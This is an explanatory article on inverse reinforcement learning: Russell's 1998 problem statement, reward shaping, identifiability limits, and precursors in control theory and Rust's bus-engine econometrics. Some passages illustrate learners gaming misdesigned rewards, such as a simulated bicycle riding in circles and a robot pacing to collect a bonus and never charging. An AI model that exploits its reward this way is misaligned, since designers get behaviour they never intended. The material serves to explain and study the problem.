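# Inferring Reward Functions from Observed Behavior: Stuart Russell's 1998 Proposal

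## Reinforcement learning in the 1990s and its fixed reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward an agent is maximizing from its observed behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in July 1998 in a three-page conference abstract, "Learning agents for uncertain environments". The name comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a designer supplies the reward and a computer searches for the behavior that maximizes it.

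By the mid-1990s, ordinary reinforcement learning had a settled vocabulary and a few working systems. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) described its appeal as the promise of "a way of programming agents by reward and punishment" without having to specify how to do the task. They added that the computational obstacles were formidable.

### A robot and two chargers

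Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery is standing in a hall. A slow charger is to its left. A fast charger is to its right, at the far end of a corridor, behind a door that sometimes sticks. The designer awards 5 points for reaching the slow charger and 10 for reaching the fast one, and the task ends when the robot plugs in.

Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Its *states* are the situations the robot can be in, here the hall and the corridor, plus the two chargers where the task ends. Its *actions* are the moves open to the robot, left and right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and the *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. For the robot they look like this:

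| State | Action | Where the robot ends up | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Left | Slow charger | 5 |
| Hall | Right | Corridor | 0 |
| Corridor | Left | Hall | 0 |
| Corridor | Right | Fast charger 8 times in 10, otherwise still in the corridor | 8 |

The 8 in the last row is 10 points times the 0.8 chance of getting through the door. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the door sticks two times in ten no matter how often the robot has already pushed it.

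The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. It shrinks a reward for every step the robot has to wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away counts as 0.9 and a point two steps away as 0.81. Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be seen as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite.

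A *policy* is a rule saying which action to take in each state. The robot can go left or right in both the hall and the corridor, so there are only four fixed policies. A *value function* gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy. If the robot always goes right, its expected immediate reward in the corridor is 8 points, and two times in ten it is in the corridor again one step later. The corridor's value V therefore satisfies V = 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, which gives about 9.8. The hall is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 times that, or about 8.8. Going left from the hall earns 5 points, while going right in the hall and left in the corridor keeps the robot walking back and forth forever with no reward.

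### From reward to policy

Going right is plainly the best policy here, and with four candidates one can check them all. Larger problems rule that out, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and backgammon alone has about 10²⁰ states. The standard way around this is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the form that Kaelbling and colleagues give it, with V(s) now standing for the value of state s under the best possible policy, it reads:

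V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over every state s′ the robot might reach. A state's value is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. Once the solver finds it, the best policy is to take the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

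Value iteration, one method of solving the equations, starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. If the robot's two states start at zero, the first pass gives the hall 5 and the corridor 8. The hall's value comes from the slow charger, because one pass accounts for only one move and the fast charger is two moves away. The second pass raises the hall to 7.2, through the corridor, and the corridor to 9.4. With further passes, the values settle at 8.8 and 9.8, which are the values of always going right.

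The robot's best action depends on the discount factor γ and the rewards. If γ falls to 0.5, the long route from the hall is worth only 4.4, so the robot should take the slow charger. If γ stays at 0.9 but the designer awards 9 points for the slow charger instead of 5, the robot should also take the slow charger. Kaelbling and colleagues give a stronger example, a small network of states in which three common ways of adding up future reward recommend three different first moves.

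All this assumes that the solver knows the dynamics. Reinforcement learning in the strict sense deals with the case where the robot does not know them and has to learn by trial and error. After each move the robot receives a reward and sees its new state, but nobody tells it which move would have been best in the long run. Algorithms of the period such as Q-learning adjusted the estimated value of each action after taking it, toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learner has to discover the dynamics and the policy, but the reward is set from outside and the learner cannot change it.

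### Writing the reward by hand

Someone therefore had to write the reward function. Treatments of the subject usually take it as "given and fixed", as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, though in practice the correct one is rarely clear. In one application from the 1996 survey, Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained a simulated controller for four elevators serving ten floors to minimize the average squared waiting time. Squaring makes one passenger's two-minute wait count as much as four one-minute waits. That may well match how passengers feel about waiting, but the designers chose it, and a different exponent could have produced a different controller.

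A second difficulty is that the reward that most directly reflects the goal is often the hardest to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* gives the typical example of a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A learner that starts out moving at random may take a very long time to receive the 1. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The 1996 survey recommended a similar practice, rewarding the agent where possible for steps toward the goal as well as for reaching it, because this can speed up learning significantly.

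An experiment with a simulated bicycle showed how that advice can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program that could keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half. The learning algorithm had worked, and, as Randløv and Alstrøm recognized, their own reward function had favored circling.

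The same problem can arise with the charging robot. Suppose the designer tries to hurry it toward the fast charger by adding 3 points every time it steps from the hall into the corridor. Going straight to the fast charger is now worth 3 + 8.8 = 11.8. But the robot can also step back and forth between the hall and the corridor, collecting 3 points every second move. With γ = 0.9 that adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy under the new reward is to keep doing this and never charge.

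A designer who sees this happen changes the reward and tries again. The direct evidence of how common this routine is comes from later. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked about the design process behind some of them. All eight teams that described theirs had followed some version of this routine. They wrote down a weighted sum of measurements, trained with it, watched the car, and adjusted the weights or the measurements, repeating the process until the driving looked satisfactory.

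Behavior that looks right in testing is weak evidence that the reward is right. For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues were able to compare the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. Tuning can also fit a reward to the designer's algorithm and training time, with unknown effects under other conditions. These papers appeared two decades after the bicycle example, so their figures do not describe the 1990s, but they suggest that experience had not eliminated the problem.

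### Which added rewards are harmless

The year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy as it was. Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada were Russell's co-authors on the paper. Their answer uses a *potential*, a number Φ(s) that the designer attaches to each state and can choose freely. The added reward F for moving from state s to state s′ must then be

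F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer gives the learner points for moving to a state of higher potential and takes points away for moving back. Suppose the robot's corridor has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of zero. Stepping into the corridor now earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. Stepping back loses 3 points, which count as 2.7 because the loss comes one move later. The two cancel, so the robot again gains nothing by pacing up and down. The robot also loses 3 points when it leaves the corridor for the fast charger, so the total for that route from the hall is 8.8, the same as before anyone added a bonus.

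Klassen sets out the short general proof step by step. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the problem with the added reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

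Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer assumes nothing further about the problem, the only safe changes to the reward are potential-based rewards and the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory. Any other change leads to a worse policy in some problems. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to added rewards that did not come from a potential. The bicycle's reward for progress fits that description, because a potential-based reward would also have included a matching penalty for moving away from the goal.

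The theorem doesn't specify which potential to choose. One good choice is the value function, because then every state in the altered problem has a best value of zero and the learner hardly needs to look ahead. Nobody has the value function in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one experiment, the learner had to cross a grid on which each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

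This result is a problem for anyone trying to infer reward from behavior, because there are infinitely many potentials, and each yields a different reward function with the same best policy. Even someone who watched the robot go right forever could not tell which of these reward functions its designer wrote.

### Russell's research in 1997

Behavioral cloning was already one way to do without a reward function. A person performs the task, such as steering a vehicle, and the computer uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the person's action from the state.

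Russell's own published work at the time focused on other problems. *Uncertain Learning Agents* (Russell, 1997), a one-paragraph invited abstract for the European Conference on Machine Learning, is mainly about partial observability, where an agent cannot see everything that matters about its situation. Russell argued that AI had only recently begun to take this problem seriously, even though it is perhaps the main reason an intelligent agent needs memory and internal representations.

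In an MDP, the robot always knows which state it is in. Suppose instead that another robot may be using the fast charger, that the robot can't tell from the hall, and that a wasted trip earns nothing. The long route was worth 8.8 and the slow charger is worth 5, so the robot should set off down the corridor only if it puts the chance of a free charger above about 57 percent. To estimate that chance and revise it as evidence comes in, say after passing a freshly charged robot in the hall, it needs a probabilistic model of its surroundings. Kaelbling and colleagues use the term belief state for the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the states the world might be in. The agent updates these by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Finding the best policy over belief states is much harder than solving an ordinary MDP, and the exact methods of the time were computationally intractable.

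Russell listed the methods he was developing for such environments: learning complex models of a partially observable, random environment, using those models to keep track of what is going on, and reinforcement learning with behavior described at several levels of detail. He did not say in the abstract where the reward comes from. The title of his abstract a year later, in 1998, uses nearly the same words, "learning agents" and "uncertain", but in that abstract he treated the reward as the unknown.

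## The question Russell asked in 1998

Later reference works quote the definition of the reward-inference problem from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In that wording, an observer has:

- measurements of what an agent does over time, under varied circumstances
- measurements of what the agent's senses take in
- a model of the physical environment, which includes the agent's own body

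The task is to determine "the reward function that the agent is optimizing".

Russell presented the idea at the eleventh Annual Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT) in Madison, Wisconsin, on July 24–26, 1998. It appears on pages 101 to 103 of the conference proceedings (Bartlett and Mansour, 1998). COLT mainly published mathematical results about learning. The 32 papers in ML Anthology's *COLT 1998* (1998) include one on learning from both labeled and unlabeled data and another on learning patterns by asking queries.

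The three pages probably covered other subjects besides the reward question. Russell's reference list has 23 entries, and more than half are about probabilistic models, partial observability or ordinary reinforcement learning, the topics of his abstract from the year before. Most of the others are studies of animals or works from economics.

### Two prizes at different distances

Suppose an animal stands at a fork. Prize L is one step to the left, prize R is two steps to the right, and taking either ends the trial. The observer knows that the animal discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step and wants to know how much the animal values R compared with L.

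The animal goes right. At the fork, the discounted value of R is 0.9² × R and that of L is 0.9 × L. If the animal is maximizing discounted reward, R must be worth at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much as L. This trial sets no upper limit, since the animal would also have gone right if R were worth a hundred times as much as L.

The observer now moves R to five steps away and leaves L where it was. This time the animal goes left, so 0.9⁵ × R is at most 0.9 × L, and R is worth at most 1/0.9⁴, or 1.52, times as much as L. Repeating the original trial would not have produced that upper limit, which is why it is useful to watch an agent in varied circumstances.

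With the ratio between 1.11 and 1.52, the observer can say something about layouts that the animal has never faced:

| Steps to R (L is one step away) | Going right is best if R is worth at least | Animal's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 × L | Right (observed) |
| 3 | 1.23 × L | Not settled |
| 5 | 1.52 × L | Left (observed) |
| 8 | 2.09 × L | Left (predicted) |

At eight steps, every ratio in the range is below the threshold of 2.09, so the observer can predict that the animal will go left without knowing the exact ratio. At three steps, the threshold is 1.23, which is inside the range, so either choice would narrow the range, to 1.11–1.23 or to 1.23–1.52.

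A program that had copied the rule "go to R" from the first trial would have no basis for either judgment. A better rule, fitted to both trials, might use a cutoff such as "go right if R is within three steps". That rule gives the correct answer for the eight-step layout. But if L were six steps away and R seven, R would be one step farther than L, as in the first trial. The inferred range therefore predicts that the animal will go right, while the cutoff rule predicts that it will go left.

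Observing an agent in more varied circumstances also helps narrow down the many reward functions that fit its behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behavior in two environments determines its reward function up to an added constant, if the environments' dynamics differ enough. The proof assumes that the agent chooses probabilistically, with better actions more likely but not certain, so how often it takes each action also provides information about its reward function.

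### What the agent senses, and what its world allows

In another trial, R is two steps away but hidden behind a screen, and the animal goes left. This trial is no evidence about R's value, because the animal could not see R. An observer who measures what reaches the animal's senses can therefore discard the trial. Without that measurement, the observer might overlook the screen and conclude that R is worth at most 1.11 times as much as L.

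Often the agent has some evidence but not enough to be sure. Suppose R is worth 1.3 times as much as L, and the animal can smell R faintly but can't tell whether it is there. If a wasted trip earns nothing, the animal should go right only when it thinks the chance of finding R is above about 77 percent. Going left could then mean that it values R less or that it doubts R is there. To tell which, the observer has to work out the animal's beliefs as well as its reward.

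*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) addresses that larger problem. The method assumes that agents know the basic structure of their task but not its exact parameters, and it infers their beliefs from a model of the task. It was tested on simulated agents catching fireflies in a virtual-reality task from neuroscience.

The model of the environment connects each action to its consequences. Suppose a gate in front of R is shut half the time, and an animal that finds it shut gets nothing. The animal knows these odds, but the observer has never noticed the gate. As before, the animal goes right when R is two steps away and left when it is five steps away. Given the gate, R must be worth between 2.22 and 3.05 times as much as L, but the observer still calculates a range of 1.11 to 1.52. Both choices fit the observer's account, so the observer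 can't detect the mistake from the data.

The agent's body belongs in the model for the same reason. If R is on a ledge that the animal cannot climb, going left is no evidence that it prefers L.

Later researchers usually write the problem as an MDP with an unknown reward function. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the observer a set of states, a set of actions and recorded sequences of both, and ask for the reward function that best explains the sequences. In the classical form, the observer also knows the dynamics. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same task as finding the reward function parameters that best explain an expert's behavior.

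This version omits sensory inputs because an agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. Arora and Doshi mention that some methods use partially observable models instead, but the MDP is by far the most popular choice. The standard formulation is therefore narrower than Russell's, and it leaves out uncertainty about the state, which his work at the time was largely about.

### Predicting an agent, copying it and recovering its reward

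An observer might want to predict what an agent will do next, build a machine that behaves the same way, or find out what the agent's reward is. These aims are easy to confuse because the same recordings of behavior can serve all three, but success at one does not guarantee success at another.

When a self-driving car merges onto a freeway, the aim is to predict what other drivers will do. Course slides from McGill University (2024) list modeling other agents, both adversarial and cooperative, as a separate motive for inferring rewards. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Ziebart and colleagues inferred a reward function from the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths they had held back for testing. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence that the drivers were maximizing that particular reward. Similarly,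 the observer at the fork can predict the eight-step choice equally well with a ratio of 1.2 or 1.5.

Copying behavior does not require knowing the reward either. Behavioral cloning reproduces actions without assuming they are good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did infer rewards, but their goal was to perform about as well as the expert. They showed that their algorithm achieves this, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

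Recovering the reward is the hardest of the three to check, because a reward can fit the behavior perfectly without explaining anything. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example using the probabilistic model of choice, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. An animal that goes right three times in four would get a reward of −0.29 for going right and −1.39 for going left. These rewards reproduce the three-to-one split exactly, but they only restate it in different units, and their predictions can be wrong if the dynamics change.

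The choice of aim also affects how researchers measure error. Arora and Doshi reject comparing the inferred and true reward functions directly, since rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the best policy. They also find it inadequate to count the states in which two policies differ, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. A more useful measure is the *inverse learning error*, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the policy learned from the inferred reward, both calculated under the true reward.

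Suppose L is worth 10 and R is worth 13, but the observer estimates that R is worth only 1.2 times as much as L. When R is three steps away, the best choice is to go right, which has a discounted value of 9.5. A machine trained on the observer's estimate goes left and gets 9.0, a loss of about 5 percent. When R is eight steps away, the machine loses nothing. Someone building the machine might accept the 5 percent loss, but someone studying what the animal values would still have the wrong ratio.

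### What the observer has to assume

The phrase "the reward function that the agent is optimizing" assumes that there is one such function and that it stays the same while the observer is watching. Suppose R is food, which is worth three times as much as L when the animal is hungry and the same as L when the animal is full. If the animal is hungry in the two-step trial and full in the five-step trial, it will go right and then left, as in the original example. The inferred range of 1.11 to 1.52 contains neither of the true ratios. The observer can fix this by including hunger in the state, so that a single reward function covers both conditions, but only if the observer can measure hunger.

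The word "optimizing" adds a second assumption, that the agent chooses well. An animal that never plans more than four steps ahead will go left when R is five steps away, no matter how much R is worth, so the upper limit of 1.52 would be wrong. Later definitions differ on how good the choices have to be. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) refers to "observed, optimal behavior", whereas Abbeel and Ng's 2011 entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses "(nearly) optimal".

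Allowing for mistakes does not remove the difficulty, because the observer then needs a model of the mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes two results on this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's behavior alone is generally not enough to infer both its reward function and how it turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate showed that assuming a particular model of choice almost always produces an incorrect reward function if the model is wrong. Most methods in the field assume such a model, so the second result applies to them. It does not establish how large the error will be in a given case, and in some uses, such as the eight-step prediction, a somewhat wrong ratio does no harm.

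Another assumption is that the observer knows how the environment works. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), methods generally take this information as given, either as explicit dynamics or through recorded trajectories. Some researchers have relaxed this assumption. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013), the observer has only the demonstrations and does not know the dynamics, the reward or how close the agent's policy is to optimal.

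Even a correct physical model isn't always enough to infer an agent's reward, because the agent acts on what it believes about the world. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations. It can also be useful to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, for whom the reward is reasonably clear, 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the direction of a player's serves reveals what the player believes about the chances of winning. If neither the beliefs nor the reward is known, a serve to the left may reflect either one.

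The two-prize calculation also relied on the discount factor. If the animal's true factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the same two choices imply a ratio between 1.25 and 2.44. Researchers often treat the discount factor as known, although the observer usually cannot measure it directly.

### Which motives date from 1998

Later accounts credit the 1998 abstract with several reasons for solving the problem. Arora and Doshi attribute two to it: a solution would help build computational models of human and animal behavior, and a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does. Russell's reference list includes works on animals, which is consistent with the first reason, but the citations don't show what he argued from them.

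According to other accounts, the use of inferred rewards to learn from demonstrations and to find out how an agent balances competing goals, such as speed and cost, also dates to 1998. Russell cited Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives, which is at least compatible with an interest in such trade-offs.

The earliest documented source for much of the wording now associated with these motives is the 2000 paper that gave the first algorithms. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called reinforcement learning a potential model for "human and animal learning", as Rawat and Rust quote them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also credits them with the often-repeated claim that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. The 2000 paper's abstract also names apprenticeship learning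 as a way to acquire skilled behavior.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng promised near-expert performance without recovering the expert's reward. Their 2011 encyclopedia entry uses driving to explain why one might infer a reward from behavior, since a designer would otherwise have to weigh speed against following distance, lane changes and distance from the curb.

Researchers' citations show the same split between 1998 and 2000. An undated copy of the publisher's record for Russell's abstract shows 152 citations and 1,925 downloads, 543 of them from the preceding 12 months. People were still reading it, but the citation count is low for the text that posed the problem, probably in part because many authors cite the 2000 paper instead. Rawat and Rust credit Ng and Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning, as does *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*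 (2016), whereas Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 abstract.

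## Earlier versions of the question in economics and control theory

Researchers had tried to infer the objective behind observed decisions before Russell's 1998 proposal. Control engineers asked the question in the early 1960s, and in 1987 an economist estimated a maintenance manager's costs from ten years of repair records. They started with different information than Russell's observer has, and they wanted the answer for different reasons.

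### Controllers and the costs they minimize

A control engineer designs a rule that keeps a system near a target, such as one that holds an aircraft at a set altitude. In optimal control, the engineer first writes down a cost function and then solves for the rule, or policy, that minimizes it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) instead started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, and looked for the cost functions that lead to that policy. They found ways to solve some simple cases.

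A year later Rudolf Kalman gave a complete answer for a restricted class of systems. The system and its controller both had to be linear and constant over time, with a single control input. The engineer had to be able to measure every state variable. The cost had to be quadratic, such as a sum of squared errors and squared effort.

The smallest example has one state variable x, the distance from the target, which changes at the rate ax + u. Here a describes how the system drifts when left alone, and u is the control. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, so u = −kx. The cost is the total over time of qx² + u², where q sets how much distance matters compared with effort. Ordinary optimal control goes from q to k:

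k = a + √(a² + q)

The inverse problem goes from k to q:

q = k² − 2ak

With a = 1, a controller with k = 3 is optimal for q = 3. A controller with k = 1.5 also brings the system back to the target, but to be optimal it would need q = −0.75, a cost that falls as the system moves away from the target. Kalman's costs exclude this, so the second controller is not optimal for any of them.

Kalman's general test uses the return difference, which is found by cutting the feedback loop, sending in a signal of a single frequency, and subtracting what comes back from what went in. A stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if this difference is at least as large as the original signal at every frequency. In the example, the return difference for a constant signal is 2 times the signal when k = 3 and 0.5 times when k = 1.5, so only the first controller passes.

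Kalman took the dynamics and the entire control law as given and recovered the costs. An observer of behavior has a harder job, because recorded actions reveal the control law only in the situations that came up.

Engineers soon applied the idea to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what a human operator is optimizing when steering a machine. They complained that designers adjusted cost functions until the result looked good, much as designers of reward functions did later. They also warned that without restrictions on the cost function, even an unstable system can count as optimal.

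Earlier researchers had guessed a cost function and tested it. In a 1960 study that Obermayer and Muckler describe, Leonard took mathematical models fitted to human operators and varied their parameters to see whether other settings would reduce the mean squared tracking error. The operators were usually close to the minimum, except when controlling the ailerons of a simulated F-80 aircraft, where they steered loosely and concentrated on pitch. In that task, they were probably not trying to minimize mean squared error.

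In 1965, Obermayer and Muckler instead calculated the costs from published models of human operators, to find what objective explains a person's behavior. Their data were inconclusive and some of the models did not fit Kalman's theory, but some trends were consistent with operators who optimize.

### Asking for the weights

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives, which Russell cited, describes a different approach, in which an analyst learns how someone weighs several attributes of an outcome by asking them. Suppose a commuter says they are indifferent between a 30-minute trip that costs $6 and a 50-minute trip that costs $2. If the commuter's preferences are a weighted sum of time and money, saving 20 minutes is worth $4, or 20 cents a minute. The analyst can then rank trips the commuter has never considered.

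The result is a weighted sum of measured attributes, the same form that many later researchers gave to reward functions. But each question concerns a single choice whose consequences the analyst has spelled out, so the analyst does not have to interpret a sequence of actions. The analyst can also adjust the options until the commuter is indifferent, which gives an exact ratio, whereas the observer at the fork could infer only a range. However, the method requires someone who can answer questions and whose answers match what they do.

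### Labor demand and expectations

In a 1978 study of labor demand, which Russell also cited, Thomas Sargent inferred an objective from choices over time. Hiring and firing are costly, so a firm has to consider future wages when it makes these choices. When wages fall, it may hire many people if it expects the fall to last for years, but almost nobody if it expects the fall to last a month. An economist who sees little hiring after wages fall can't tell whether adjusting the workforce is expensive or the firm expected wages to recover.

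Sargent dealt with this by assuming that the firm had rational expectations about wages. He also assumed a quadratic objective, which gives a linear hiring rule, as in Kalman's setting. These assumptions let him estimate the parameters of the firm's objective from American data on employment and wages. The data were national totals, so the decision-maker was a representative firm rather than an observed employer.

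### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied one person, Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run and may break down on the road, but a replacement costs thousands of dollars.

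Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated his model on 104 of them, using 8,156 monthly observations that included only 60 engine replacements. Puzzlingly, the company replaced engines in its 1979 buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in its 1975 buses, even though replacing an engine in the newer models cost about 25 percent more.

Rust modeled the problem as an MDP. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The actions are to keep the engine or to replace it. If Zurcher keeps it, the mileage rises by zero, one or two steps during the month, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the odometer readings. If he replaces it, the count restarts at zero. Rust wanted to infer the replacement cost, RC, and the rate at which monthly operating costs rise with mileage. Operating costs include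 maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the cost of goodwill lost through breakdowns.

In an ordinary MDP like this one, the best policy is a fixed threshold, such as replacing every engine at 250,000 miles. The records don't fit such a policy, since mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 across the fleet. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things the records left out. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running well, or every bay in the workshop might have been full. Rust added a random term to each action's payoff to represent this information, which Zurcher sees but the economist does not.

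He assumed that these terms follow a particular bell-like distribution, called extreme value, and that they are independent from month to month given the mileage. The Bellman equation then has a convenient form. Let c(x) be the operating cost at mileage x, with c(0) set to zero. Let v be the value of each action apart from its random term, in units that the size of the random terms determines:

v(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ Σ T(x, keep, x′) V(x′)

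v(x, replace) = −RC + γ Σ T(0, keep, x′) V(x′)

V(x) = ln( exp v(x, keep) + exp v(x, replace) )

The logarithm in the last line takes the place of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It is the expected value of the better action before the random terms are known. The same assumption gives the probability that Zurcher replaces the engine:

P(replace | x) = exp v(x, replace) / ( exp v(x, keep) + exp v(x, replace) )

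This probability is about 4.7 percent if keeping the engine is better by 3 units, and about 12 percent if it is better by 2.

The likelihood of the records is calculated by multiplying together, for every bus and month, the probability of what Zurcher did and the probability of the mileage that followed. Rust's program started with a guess at the two costs, solved the Bellman equation, calculated the likelihood, and adjusted the guess to make the records more likely. He called the method the nested fixed point algorithm because the MDP has to be solved completely inside the outer search for each guess. With about 16,000 observations, one evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC, including about a minute for the Bellman equation.

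| | Newer buses (bought 1979–1983) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Estimated replacement cost, in model units (standard error) | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Actual average replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

Choices alone determine the two costs only relative to the size of the random terms. Rust used the actual price of a replacement to convert them into dollars. For the 1975 buses, 10.08 units correspond to $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746. For the newer buses, converting the printed estimates gives an increase in operating costs of about $3.90, slightly more than the $3.75 Rust reports. Either way, operating costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines earlier despite the higher price.

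### How much the records could settle

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. He compared a discount factor of 0.9999 with one of zero, under which Zurcher would weigh only the current month's costs. When operating costs were assumed to rise in a straight line, the forward-looking model fitted better. The p-values were about 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the 1975 buses. For all the buses together the p-value was far below 0.01, but the combined test assumes that both groups have the same costs, which another of Rust's tests rejected. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved some discrepancies in the archived data and reproduced the myopia tests with essentially the same p-values.

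This result depends on the assumption that operating costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust let costs follow a cubic curve, the two discount factors fitted almost equally well, because a short-sighted manager whose costs climb steeply can make the same choices as a far-sighted one whose costs climb slowly. Rust rejected the short-sighted explanation because the costs it implied were implausible. For the 1975 buses, monthly operating costs would rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine.

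Rust's study is one of the best known to infer an objective from behavior, but it also relied on asking the person. Few engines had lasted beyond 300,000 miles, so the data could not separate the cost curves, and Rust again used outside knowledge to choose among them. He showed Zurcher the replacement probabilities that each curve implied and asked him which best represented his behavior. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 percent a month after 350,000 miles.

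Rust tested the assumption that Zurcher's private information is independent from month to month. He found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses, but rejected it for the newer ones. The model's predictions were reasonable but not exact. For the 1975 buses, it predicted replacement at an average of 287,892 miles, while the actual average was 257,336.

Rust wanted to use the costs to predict how many engines the company would buy at a different price. Prices had barely changed, so a regression of purchases on prices would have had almost no variation to use. Once he had the costs, Rust could change the price in the model and solve for Zurcher's new policy. The predictions of the forward-looking and short-sighted models agreed at the price the company had actually paid but differed considerably at other prices.

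### Do people obey Bellman's principle?

Bellman's principle of optimality holds that the remaining decisions must be the best ones available from the current state, whatever earlier decisions led to it. Suppose Zurcher plans on Monday to replace an engine on Friday, then puts it off on Friday despite learning nothing new. He has violated the principle, but his records would show only that he kept the engine.

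In *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?*, Rust (1992) asked whether people in general behave optimally. Russell's reference list includes a 1994 version of the paper. Researchers cannot answer this question from records of choices without making assumptions about the reward, since any pattern of choices is optimal under some reward function. Rust's conclusion that the bus records were broadly consistent with optimal behavior therefore rests on a joint test of whether Zurcher optimized and whether his costs had the assumed form.

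Rust later became more skeptical, and in *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?* (2019) he called unbounded rationality an "empirically untenable assumption". Rawat and Rust add that programs such as AlphaZero beat every human at chess and Go, so humans evidently do not optimize perfectly. Researchers have done little work on inferring rewards from people who optimize imperfectly, or on telling whether they do so because they can't find the best action or because their beliefs are wrong.

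### Structural estimation and inverse reinforcement learning

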